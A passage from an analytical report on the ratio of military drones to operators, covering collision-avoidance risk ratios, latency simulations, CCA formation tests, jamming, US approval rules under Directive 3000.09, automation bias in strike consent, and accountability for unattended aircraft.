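| ICAO: other aircraft has no such system | Pilot on board | Collision | 0.18 |
| ICAO: both aircraft have one and both pilots obey | Pilots on board | Collision | 0.04 |
| ICAO: other aircraft has one but its pilot ignores it | Pilot on board | Collision | 0.32 |
| ASTM: other aircraft reports its position | Drone or remote pilot | Near collision | 0.18 |
| ASTM: other aircraft does not | Drone or remote pilot | Near collision | 0.30 |
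| NASA's MQ-9 study | Remote pilot | Loss of well clear | 0.01 |

ICAO allows a higher ratio when the other pilot ignores the system than when the other aircraft has none. Linked systems tell one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, so a pilot who disobeys may move the same way as the other aircraft. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew descended as TCAS instructed and the other followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had told them to climb. The collision killed 71 people.

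NASA's pilots lost well clear in three of 265 conflicts. All 265 would have broken the margin if the pilot had done nothing. With so few losses, the true ratio could be as high as about 0.03. It still looks far better than the others, partly because pilots had nearly a minute's notice and the researchers excluded the slowest pilot. The table also doesn't compare the same system with and without automatic manoeuvres, which would be the most useful comparison for a busy operator.

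Smith (2023) tested several levels of automation with ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters and air taxis. Helicopter pilots in an air taxi simulator obeyed every collision avoidance order within 5 seconds, and there were no near collisions. This is encouraging for a pilot flying one aircraft, but it doesn't show how quickly someone would respond while looking at another aircraft's display.

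The Flight Safety Foundation reported that early computer simulations suggested a 10- to 20-fold improvement in avoiding near collisions with ACAS X compared with TCAS II. But when Stroeve varied both pilot behaviour and the system in simulations, he found that pilot performance made a much larger difference than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa, so better logic helps little if pilots don't act on its advice in time.

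### The pilot inside the number

Most published ratios depend on assumptions about how the pilot responds. Stroeve explains that the usual model has the pilot respond 5 seconds after the first order and 2.5 seconds after any later one. When he added sensor errors and more varied pilots, near collisions were often more likely than in conventional estimates.

The conventional method also leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. It combines only simulations in which both pilots respond and simulations in which one does not. The omission is small for two airliners, because if each pilot independently fails to respond 10 percent of the time, both fail in only 1 percent of encounters. But if one operator is responsible for both aircraft, a single distraction can prevent both responses, and that figure could approach 10 percent.

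Average response rates can hide a similar problem. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that models which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk in those where pilots are least likely to respond. For example, pilots who respond 90 percent of the time on average could be responding 95 percent of the time in eight out of nine encounters and 50 percent of the time in the ninth. If the ninth is also the most dangerous, a simulation that uses 90 percent for every encounter will underestimate the danger.

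The risk ratio therefore changes with the number of drones per operator, even if the equipment stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a system has a ratio of 0.05 when its operator is free and 0.40 when the operator is busy with another drone. In Saephan and Sadler's civil queueing model, radio calls kept a pilot busy 28 percent of the time with four aircraft and 55 percent with eight. If the pilot could not break off a call, the average ratio would be about 0.15 with four aircraft and 0.24 with eight. A developer who tested the system only with a free operator would report 0.05, which describes an operation with one drone per operator.

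How low the ratio should be depends partly on how well pilots avoid each other now. In *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation*, Amerson, Ryker and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 137 civil pilots looked for traffic in flight. Less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow range of angles. The researchers argue that a drone should be at least as safe as two pilots spotting each other by eye.

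That is a higher standard than matching one pilot, because the crew of another aircraft usually can't see a small drone. If two pilots each failed to see the other half of the time, independently, both would fail in a quarter of encounters. A drone that nobody can see would have to match that failure rate by itself. A fighter-sized CCA is easier to see, but only slightly easier at night or in cloud.

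### Thirty seconds and one message in five

Slow responses can also cause trouble while aircraft are still miles apart. In a 2022 NASA simulation of civil cargo flights, Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues tested how long a drone can take to follow a controller's instruction, and how many instructions can go missing, before aircraft come too close (*Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*).

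In the simulation, three streams of traffic merged on their way into a regional airport. Each run had 100 flights, of which 10, 30 or 50 were remotely piloted. The remotely piloted aircraft were all either ATR 72s, which are twin-engine turboprops, or smaller and slower Cessna 208s. Software acted as the controller. The researchers delayed its instructions to the remotely piloted aircraft by up to two minutes and discarded up to half of them. Near the airport, they counted a loss of separation when two aircraft came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

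No losses of separation occurred with response times of up to 30 seconds and fewer than 20 percent of messages missing, even when half the traffic was remotely piloted. Losses began to appear beyond those levels. With a two-minute response time and half the messages missing, there were 15 to 22 per run, depending on the traffic mix and aircraft type.

When an aircraft failed to respond, the software sent a new instruction, but by then the conflict was more urgent. If messages are lost at random, the chance of losing two in a row is 4 percent at a 20 percent loss rate and 25 percent at a 50 percent loss rate.

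Most of these losses were far from collisions. In the Cessna runs, the aircraft were 1.6 nautical miles apart on average. The ATRs came closer, to an average of 0.75 nautical miles (about 4,600 feet), slightly more than the 4,000 feet that DAA protects. Bulusu and colleagues suggest that the Cessnas stayed farther apart because they were slower and could turn more sharply.

Arrival delays shrank as safety got worse, because aircraft that ignored an instruction to slow down or go round arrived sooner. With 50 ATRs and 20 percent of messages missing, the average delay fell from 96.5 seconds to 48.5 as the response time rose from zero to two minutes. Anyone tracking only delays could mistake this for an improvement.

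The simulation had one remote pilot per aircraft, no wind or navigation errors and no onboard DAA, so its thresholds are not limits for a real fleet. But they show that an operator with several aircraft has little time to spare. The 30 seconds is the time between the controller's decision and the start of the aircraft's manoeuvre. Bulusu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots hand-flying a single simulated MQ-9 took up to a minute.

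In the queueing model, a pilot with six aircraft took an average of 10 seconds to start a call and 14 to complete it, which would leave 6 seconds to enter the command and send it. With eight aircraft, the wait and the call together take 31 seconds, so time runs out before the pilot can start entering the command. Combining two civil models like this is crude, and a controller could mark some calls as urgent. But a busy operator can also miss calls altogether, and those misses come in clusters. An operator dealing with an engine failure may miss three calls in a row, whereas if 20 percent of messages were lost at random, three in a row would be lost less than 1 percent of the time.

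### Flying beside a fighter

Combat drones are harder to keep apart than cargo aircraft because they are supposed to fly close to others. In spring 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon, who directs the group that plans the future of US Marine Corps aviation, said there was still a lot to learn about getting a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fly beside an F-35 while "not hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025) reports that the Marines were experimenting with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone made by Kratos.

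Brannon was talking about cooperative traffic, meaning aircraft that can transmit their positions to each other. He did not describe a particular failure, so his remark doesn't show whether the sensors, the data link or the pilots' procedures needed the most work. But he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, because he wanted the Marines to start using these drones.

The same article describes a mock dogfight that the US Air Force announced in 2024, between a crewed F-16 and the X-62A, a modified F-16 that artificial intelligence can fly. It later emerged that the two aircraft had exchanged data throughout. The test was an achievement for cooperative flying, because the software manoeuvred hard near another aircraft without hitting it. But the X-62A did not have to find its opponent with its own sensors, as it would with non-cooperative traffic such as an enemy fighter, which would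 send it no data.

By September 2026 the American prototypes were flying with fighters. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) both describe true teaming trials as still to come. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in a test that October.

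The first formation flight of several collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) became public in November. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drones also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. They used Hivemind, mission software from the American company Shield AI. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) dates the flight to 26 October. According to *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* (UA.News), Shield AI's statement did not give the number or models of the aircraft.

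The table lists what each test had in the air. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Test | Real aircraft | Cooperation | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfight | X-62A and a crewed F-16 | Exchanged data throughout | An opponent that shares nothing |
| US Navy autonomy test, reported in January 2026 | BQM-177A jet drones | – | Real crewed aircraft, since the lead F/A-18 was virtual |
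| Flights with fighters, September 2026 | One or other CCA design and fighters | – | Full teaming |
| F-22 test, October 2026 | F-22 and one YFQ-44A | F-22 sent commands | A second drone |
| Formation flight, 26 October 2026 | Several CCAs | – | One fighter pilot with several drones |

The Navy test described in NAVAIR (2026) used a virtual fighter, which was safer but couldn't collide with anything. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* confirms that the F-22 test and the formation flight were separate. The public record therefore includes one fighter pilot with one CCA, and several CCAs together, but not one fighter pilot with several CCAs.

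The formation flight is still the best public evidence that these drones can fly as a group. It would be stronger if Shield AI or the Air Force published the distance between the aircraft, the number of hours flown and what happened when the data link failed. Sharing positions can at most keep friendly drones away from each other, not from aircraft that don't share theirs.

### Saves and collisions

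The automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16s, which performs the manoeuvre without the pilot, has the best operational record. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin credit it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. In 2016, for example, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive.

This is good evidence that pilots will accept automatic manoeuvres if they come late enough and rarely interfere. It's much weaker evidence about preventing collisions between aircraft, because the ground doesn't move whereas other aircraft do. The air-to-air version has no comparable public record of preventing collisions in service.

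Military drones have collided with crewed aircraft. In August 2011 an RQ-7 Shadow, a small American reconnaissance drone, hit the wing of a US C-130 transport over Afghanistan. The C-130 landed safely. Both aircraft belonged to the same coalition, so their operators had reason to keep them apart and were not trying to hide them from each other.

According to the US military, a Russian Su-27 fighter struck the propeller of an MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, and US forces then brought the drone down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft made contact. The fighter approached on purpose, but most risk ratios are based on encounter models that describe ordinary traffic. A slow drone is unlikely to escape a fighter that keeps coming back, no matter how early it detects the fighter.

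We can't calculate a collision rate from two collisions without knowing how many hours the drones flew near other traffic. Many military drones also fly in reserved airspace, so a low count may be due more to having few aircraft nearby than to good avoidance systems.

### Silent aircraft

Detecting an aircraft without a working transponder requires radar or a camera, but the sensor does not have to be on the drone. *Crewed/uncrewed teaming made safer with defense aviation's new avoidance tech* (Boulay, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) describes Guardian, a US Navy system that uses ground-based sensors to track air traffic within 200 nautical miles. It displays suggested turns, climbs or descents on a screen in the MQ-9's control station, and the operator makes the manoeuvre.

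Guardian was certified for defence ranges in 2023, but in January 2024 the Navy still allowed only one uncrewed aircraft at a time over its Atlantic Test Ranges. An operator able to supervise four drones could therefore have supervised only one there. Ground sensors also have to be in place before the drones arrive, which is harder in enemy territory than at a test range in Maryland.

Evidence about aircraft without transponders is thin because they are hard to record. In NASA's encounter analysis, the radar returns for these aircraft usually lacked altitudes, so the researchers gave each one a single cruising altitude drawn from a statistical distribution. Their data therefore could not include encounters in which one of these aircraft climbed or descended into a drone's path. A separation system could do well against such a model and still have trouble with a helicopter climbing out of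 a valley.

### Jammed navigation

Jamming satellite navigation can corrupt a drone's estimate of its own position and the positions that friendly aircraft report. False signals are worse than no signals, because they can make an aircraft report a wrong position as reliable.

One answer is to measure the other aircraft directly, by interrogating its transponder or using radar. ACAS Xu can combine these measurements with satellite-based reports, so it may detect when one source disagrees with the rest. Stroeve found that sensor errors often raise the estimated chance of a near collision, which is a reason to test the software with bad data as well as missing data.

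Drones can also fall back on inertial navigation, which tracks movement using gyroscopes and accelerometers. A good system drifts roughly one nautical mile per hour, so after six minutes two drones could each be about 600 feet from their calculated positions. If they drifted towards each other, a planned 1,000-foot gap would be gone. Altitude is more dependable because a drone can measure it from air pressure. A jammed formation is therefore safer at different heights than side by side.

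Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told TWZ that the software his company sells can carry out missions without satellite navigation, communications or a remote pilot. He gave no figures for how accurately the aircraft keep their distance under those conditions.

Jamming may also cut the command link. Serres and colleagues found in simulations that 3-second interruptions were acceptable for detect-and-avoid (DAA), but a jammer can block the link for much longer, which strengthens the case for avoidance software on board the aircraft.

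### Radar emissions and tactics

An enemy can detect a drone's radar signal, so a drone that must stay hidden can use cameras, receive tracks from ground radar, or let one aircraft transmit while the others listen. A camera with a range of 2.5 nautical miles gives only 9 seconds' notice of a jet closing at 1,000 knots, less than the 10 seconds that the drone in the earlier example needs to turn aside. Shared radar tracks give earlier warning but depend on a link that the enemy may jam. ViSafe's camera tests succeeded, but at closing speeds below 80 knots, and they did not test either of these problems.

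Combat manoeuvres can also look like mistakes to a separation system, because a drone may have to fly close to a tanker or turn towards an enemy. The record of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system suggests that waiting until the last safe moment can keep automatic manoeuvres from interrupting too often.

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) tested speed changes for ACAS Xr in simulation. They reduced the risk of collision, but were less safe and less efficient than turns or changes of altitude. Slowing down may therefore be a poor choice once a collision is close, even though it keeps the aircraft on its route.

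### One fault in every aircraft

A second drone's collision avoidance system does not protect against a fault that both drones share. RTCA distributes the lookup tables for ACAS Xu, about five gigabytes of data, so that manufacturers can build compatible systems. This makes coordination easier, but an error in the tables would be present in every aircraft that uses them.

TCAS II version 7.0 had a fault of this kind. In some encounters, if one pilot disobeyed its instructions, the system could fail to reverse them, so both aircraft kept climbing or kept descending. Every aircraft with version 7.0 had this fault, however well maintained. Version 7.1 corrected the logic.

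Engineers can add an independent monitor, use a backup with different software, or update a few aircraft before the rest. They also need independent tests. Stroeve points out that designers tune ACAS X using models of traffic and pilots, so a test that uses the same models may repeat those models' errors. For ACAS Xu, the designers had too few radar recordings of drones and used encounters between crewed aircraft instead. Stroeve and his colleagues built a separate simulator for Eurocontrol that can expose problems the design models miss, although its results also depend on its assumptions.

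### Alerts from several drones at once

An intruder that crosses a formation can threaten every drone in it. NASA's pilots took about 17 seconds per aircraft. At that rate, an operator with three threatened drones would not get to the third for about 34 seconds. In a head-on encounter detected 36 seconds ahead, that would leave about two seconds, which is too little time to turn.

Automatic manoeuvres remove the queue, but the drones can still block each other. Stroeve found that remotely piloted aircraft that strictly follow ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear can end up in a livelock, in which they keep manoeuvring but can't get past each other. The aircraft don't collide, but both burn fuel and neither can continue its mission.

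A priority rule could break the deadlock, for example by having the lower-numbered drone hold its course while the other goes round. The rule would need to be programmed before takeoff, in case jamming prevents the drones from coordinating in flight. It would also need an exception for a drone that can't manoeuvre. If a damaged drone has the higher number, the healthy one has to give way, and it may have to detect the problem from the other's movements alone.

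## Who approves a ratio, and does the operator still control the weapons?

No single official in the US armed forces approves a supervision ratio. A squadron that wants one operator to supervise four armed drones needs a certified aircraft and control station, crew rules that permit the arrangement, airspace to fly in, and weapons that have passed review. No public US military rule appears to set a general maximum, so approval is decided case by case. US policy on weapons requires human judgment but doesn't limit how many armed aircraft one person may supervise.

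### Four separate approvals

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft, but the armed forces certify their own. In the Air Force, engineers outside the unit that flies a drone check its design, including the control station and radio links, against a handbook of safety criteria. Checking the station is especially important when four drones share it, because a software crash can affect all of them.

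Some faults appear only after several drones have flown together for a while. In *A New Air Traffic Control*, Audronis and Abramovitz describe software from their company, Tempest Droneworx, that checks where other drones are before sending each one its next waypoint. In a test with two drones, uploading a new waypoint took less than a quarter of a second at first, but nearly 25 seconds by about the sixteenth stage of the mission. Someone approving the system after a five-minute demonstration could easily have missed this delay. The company also had to give each military agency it worked with detailed information about every aircraft, because it found no central record of how a given drone would behave.

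The command that flies the aircraft writes the crew rules. The Air Force's MQ-9 manual, for example, gives no ratio, but it requires two people for takeoff, landing and other critical phases, so a lone operator can't take several aircraft through those phases.

The drones also need permission to use the airspace. The FAA manages most American airspace, but the military decides who may enter a restricted area while it is active. In a war zone, the joint force commander appoints an airspace control authority, who assigns routes, altitudes and times. Any of these authorities can limit the number of drones, regardless of how many the operator can handle. The US Navy, for example, allowed only one at a time over its Atlantic Test Ranges.

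| Approval | Who gives it in the United States | How it can limit the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Engineers of the service that owns the aircraft | Certifies the control station for a certain number of aircraft |
| Crew rules | The command that flies the aircraft | Require more people in some phases of flight |
| Airspace | The FAA, a military range or a wartime airspace authority | Caps the number of drones in the air |
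| Weapons | The service, plus senior Pentagon officials for most autonomous weapons | Decides what a drone may do without consent |

The weakness of this system is that everyone can approve their part without anyone considering the whole operation. The engineers may confirm that the station can display four aircraft, the command that the operator has trained on it, the range that the airspace is clear, and the weapons reviewers that each drone waits for consent. They can all do this without asking what happens if two drones request consent while a third has lost its link.

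Britain assigns this responsibility more clearly. It set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people. Under the authority's rules, named senior officers called duty holders are personally answerable for risks to life from the aircraft under their command. They have to show that each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who let a squadron move from one drone per operator to three would have to justify the additional risk as a whole. Britain does not appear to publish a maximum ratio either, and duty holders, like everyone else, have little evidence about rare failures.

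The American system may change. On 30 September 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to prepare for a possible Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A similar Senate proposal would give such a command its own career fields and authority over operational testing. That could make approvals faster and more consistent, but the organisation that most wants each operator to have more drones would also judge whether the ratio works.

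### Civil waivers for up to four

American civil rules bar a person from piloting more than one small drone at a time without an FAA waiver, according to Audronis and Abramovitz. In September 2025, the FAA let a single pilot at the Las Vegas police department oversee up to four X10s, quadcopters made by the American company Skydio. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA later created a simpler process for public safety agencies, and 12 more agencies received approval, according to Skydio's sponsored article *The BVLOS revolution continues*.

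These approvals build on an earlier arrangement for single drones flown out of the pilot's sight. The drones typically stay below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, and they receive position broadcasts from nearby aircraft. Applicants also have to explain how one pilot can supervise several drones without reducing safety. Skydio's answer includes commands that let the pilot pause, lower or recall every drone with one click.

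Such a command avoids the delay when an operator has to move several threatened drones one at a time. It works because a quadcopter can stop in mid-air and land almost anywhere. An MQ-9 can do neither, and four MQ-9s descending together might encounter other aircraft below. The waivers are therefore useful evidence about small drones at low altitude, but of little use for larger ones. Skydio gives no accident rates or workload scores, so it is unclear how close four drones is to the safe limit for one pilot.

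Approval is harder to get if the software has to keep drones away from other aircraft by itself. As of July 2025, US regulations gave the FAA no basis for approving automation as the means of separation, according to *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on civil aviation. The paper proposes approving each operator for a minimum separation based on the measured performance of its whole system, including sensors, software and radio links. An aircraft approved for 1 nautical mile and another approved for 3 would have to stay 3 nautical miles apart.

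A military authority could adapt this idea to supervision ratios. If operators with five drones responded more slowly than operators with one, the authority could require a larger separation for their aircraft. That would tie the ratio to measured response times. Wing and colleagues describe their method only in general terms, so someone would still have to work out the distances.

### Why the armed forces have more freedom

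The civil one-drone rule doesn't apply to military operations, and the armed forces set their own standards for aircraft and pilots. In an active restricted area they can keep other aircraft out, so a drone that goes unattended for a minute endangers fewer people. In wartime, a commander may accept a higher risk of losing drones to avoid leaving troops without support.

This freedom has limits. In the United States, a military drone needs the FAA's permission to fly outside restricted airspace. Abroad, the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires countries to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their military ones. Airliners sometimes cross war zones, and in 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board.

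### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on armed autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, required an update within 90 days. That deadline fell in September, so a newer version may have replaced the text of 25 January 2023.

The 2023 directive does not cover unarmed drones. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive also binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

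The directive's central rule is that the design of a weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls this phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The directive has not defined "appropriate" since its first version in 2012, an omission that Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association note or criticise. The vagueness is deliberate. A 2016 US statement to the UN, cited by Just Security, explained that the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

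The directive requires the control station to show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, report the system's status, and let the operator switch functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The services must also test weapons against an enemy that adapts, certify that operators have the right training, and review whether each weapon is lawful.

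These rules don't require a person to approve every shot. Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need that approval. A service could therefore go from one armed drone per operator to five without it, provided the operator still selected every target.

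Even for autonomous weapons, the directive's list of changes that require a new review does not include the number of weapons per operator. The list covers substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. A lawyer might argue that a much higher ratio changes the mission, but the text leaves this unclear.

The closest thing to a limit on the ratio is commanders' duty to use weapons in a way consistent with their testing, certification and training. If testers had approved a system with two drones per operator, a commander would have trouble justifying five. But the duty limits the ratio only if the test report and the approval state it.

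A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows why that record could matter. In it, he tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers only weapons used against drones. If the Pentagon extended this approach to armed drones, it would have to decide whether a higher ratio was a material change. A higher ratio probably should count as one, because waiting times grow with every extra aircraft even when the equipment stays the same.

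Some armed drones could defend themselves with less human involvement. The directive exempts weapons from senior review if they protect deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles and an operator can intervene. A pilot with four CCAs could therefore let them shoot down missiles, intervening only when necessary, while still approving every other attack.

US doctrine may be moving the same way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting publication that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not release. The publication envisions AI that starts actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These can both be true because the publication describes the future and the official described current practice, so the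 official's assurance may not hold for drones that enter service in the 2030s.

### Twelve seconds for each decision

Suppose five drones find targets at the same moment, and each target will be out of reach in a minute. The operator has at most 12 seconds for each decision. NASA's drone pilots needed two or three extra seconds to respond when they switched to another aircraft, which would leave about nine seconds to judge each target. One 14-second radio call would reduce that to about six seconds per target.

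In that time, the operator has to remember what the drone was doing, study the picture, look for friendly troops and civilians, and decide whether the attack is worth the harm it may cause. If this takes 20 seconds, the operator can judge three of the five targets within the minute. The other two escape if the drones need consent, or are attacked without proper consideration if the drones fire unless the operator vetoes it. With the 30-second veto that Cummings and Mitchell used in their most automated software, the operator would finish judging only one target before the other four drones fired.

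If the five drones found targets independently and each made one request at a random time during an hour, the chance that all five requests would come within a minute of each other is about one in 2.6 million. The chance that at least two would come within 20 seconds of each other is 11 percent. But a single column of vehicles could prompt all five requests at once, and an enemy could use decoys to do the same on purpose.

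### When consent becomes a formality

An operator with nine seconds may approve whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call relying on a machine's advice instead of checking it automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who monitored a simulated flight with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's operators similarly missed a bad route after a series of good ones.

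In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had mistaken the jet for a radar-homing missile, and the battery had received no identification signal from the aircraft. A British inquiry found that the crew who fired had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have corrected its mistake as the Tornado changed course.

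According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. That is longer than the 15 seconds Cummings and colleagues give for a Patriot veto, and five times what the operator in the example has for each target. The crew could have refused to fire but still shot the Tornado down, so more time would not necessarily solve the problem. Automation bias was one cause, though not the only one.

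People can make the same kind of mistake without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported seeing them. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Each source had seemed to confirm the others. An operator could be misled in the same way if one faulty program interpreted the pictures from all five drones.

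Ramos believes software might have helped him by pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may work better at high altitude or over open ocean, where fewer things could cause errors. This is a reasonable argument for giving small drones that attack in a town a lower ratio than drones that fight other jets, although the Patriot system misidentified the Tornado even in open sky.

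### Can consent still mean something?

One way to make consent more meaningful is to make the main decision before takeoff. A commander can choose the target, the area and the time in which the drones may attack, and have lawyers and intelligence staff check the plan. This works well for a runway or a fixed radar site, but less well for anything that moves.

Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. At 30 kilometres per hour, each tank could be 10 kilometres from where it was, perhaps among vehicles that were never part of the formation. Just Security argues that it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt individual tanks. The directive's definition of a "specific target group" excludes a general class or a particular model of tank, but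 the directive doesn't explain how a drone should recognise a member of the original group after the group has broken up.

Staggering the requests gives the operator more time for each one. If the requests came one minute apart, the operator would have a minute per target, but the fifth drone would wait four minutes, long enough for a truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour to cover 2.7 kilometres. Staggering therefore suits planned raids like those of Lasar's Group better than it suits a fighter pilot under attack.

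A second operator could share the decisions or double-check them, but not both in the same minute. If two operators split the five requests, one has 20 seconds per decision and the other has 30. If both must approve every attack, they may catch more mistakes, but each is back to 12 seconds per decision. The second check is much less useful if both people see the same software recommendation, or if one approves because the other already has. Adding an operator also increases the number of people needed, which the higher ratio was meant to reduce.

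If refusal is the default, a drone holds fire unless the operator approves the strike. This is the best protection against a strike that nobody has considered, but it doesn't help if the operator approves every request without looking. It also endangers friendly troops if the target is attacking them and the operator answers late.

Jamming makes it harder to keep refusal as the default. A drone that can't reach its operator can't get consent, so an enemy could stop all five from attacking by jamming their links. Commanders would then be tempted to approve targets before the links failed. Ukraine did something similar in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their paths and strike after losing the signal.

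The need for an operator's consent can also come from policy instead of technology. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision. A military under pressure could drop that requirement without buying different drones.

None of these measures shows whether operators are really making decisions. To find out, a squadron could add wrong targets to realistic exercises without warning the operators, and count how many they reject at each ratio. If they reject nine out of ten when supervising one drone but only five out of ten with five drones, the higher ratio has weakened their control, even though they still press the same button. The exercises would need many wrong targets, because an operator who rejected all of 30 could still have a true error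 rate of up to about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Until a force has such results, it is safest to hand each attack to a crew controlling only one aircraft, as General Atomics' control software allows.

### Who answers for an unattended aircraft?

Wing and colleagues divide accountability into three questions: who must answer for an action, to whom, and for what. They were writing about keeping civil aircraft apart, but the questions are just as useful when a military drone causes harm while its operator is busy.

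Suppose an operator with four drones spends 15 minutes on an engine failure, and during that time another of the drones leaves its altitude block and hits a light aircraft. The operator may have followed their training exactly. The commander who authorised the ratio accepted that an emergency on one drone would leave the other three unattended. The manufacturer built the autopilot that was meant to hold the drone's altitude, and the engineers certified it.

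Investigators have often blamed crews who were flying a single MQ-9 or Predator when it crashed. If one operator is supervising four aircraft, blaming the operator would be fair if they ignored an alert for no good reason, but not if they were dealing with a more urgent problem and no other crew was available. In that case, the main responsibility should lie with whoever approved a ratio that made a late response likely. Britain's duty holder system identifies that person in advance, while under the four American approvals investigators might have to work it out after the crash.

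People seeking compensation for harm by the US military generally have to claim against the government instead of the individual operator, and US law bars many claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of. A bystander could therefore be seriously harmed and win nothing in court, although the military can still choose to offer compensation.

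For weapons, the directive holds people responsible at several levels. Everyone who authorises, directs or carries out an attack must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Responsibility is straightforward when one person makes one decision. Ramos, for example, told his commander at once that he had given the order to fire. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, a commander approved the formation as a target, and the software later chose the individual vehicles. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how the commander could be held responsible if the attack broke the law of war.

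With good records, investigators could more easily judge in these cases whether the operator had neglected an aircraft or had never had time to attend to it. The directive already calls for technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit. For a shared operator, the record should show which drone was selected at each moment, when every alert and request appeared, and how long the operator spent on each. The approval for the flight should state the highest ratio permitted in each phase, who would take over in an emergency, and which officer accepted the remaining risk.
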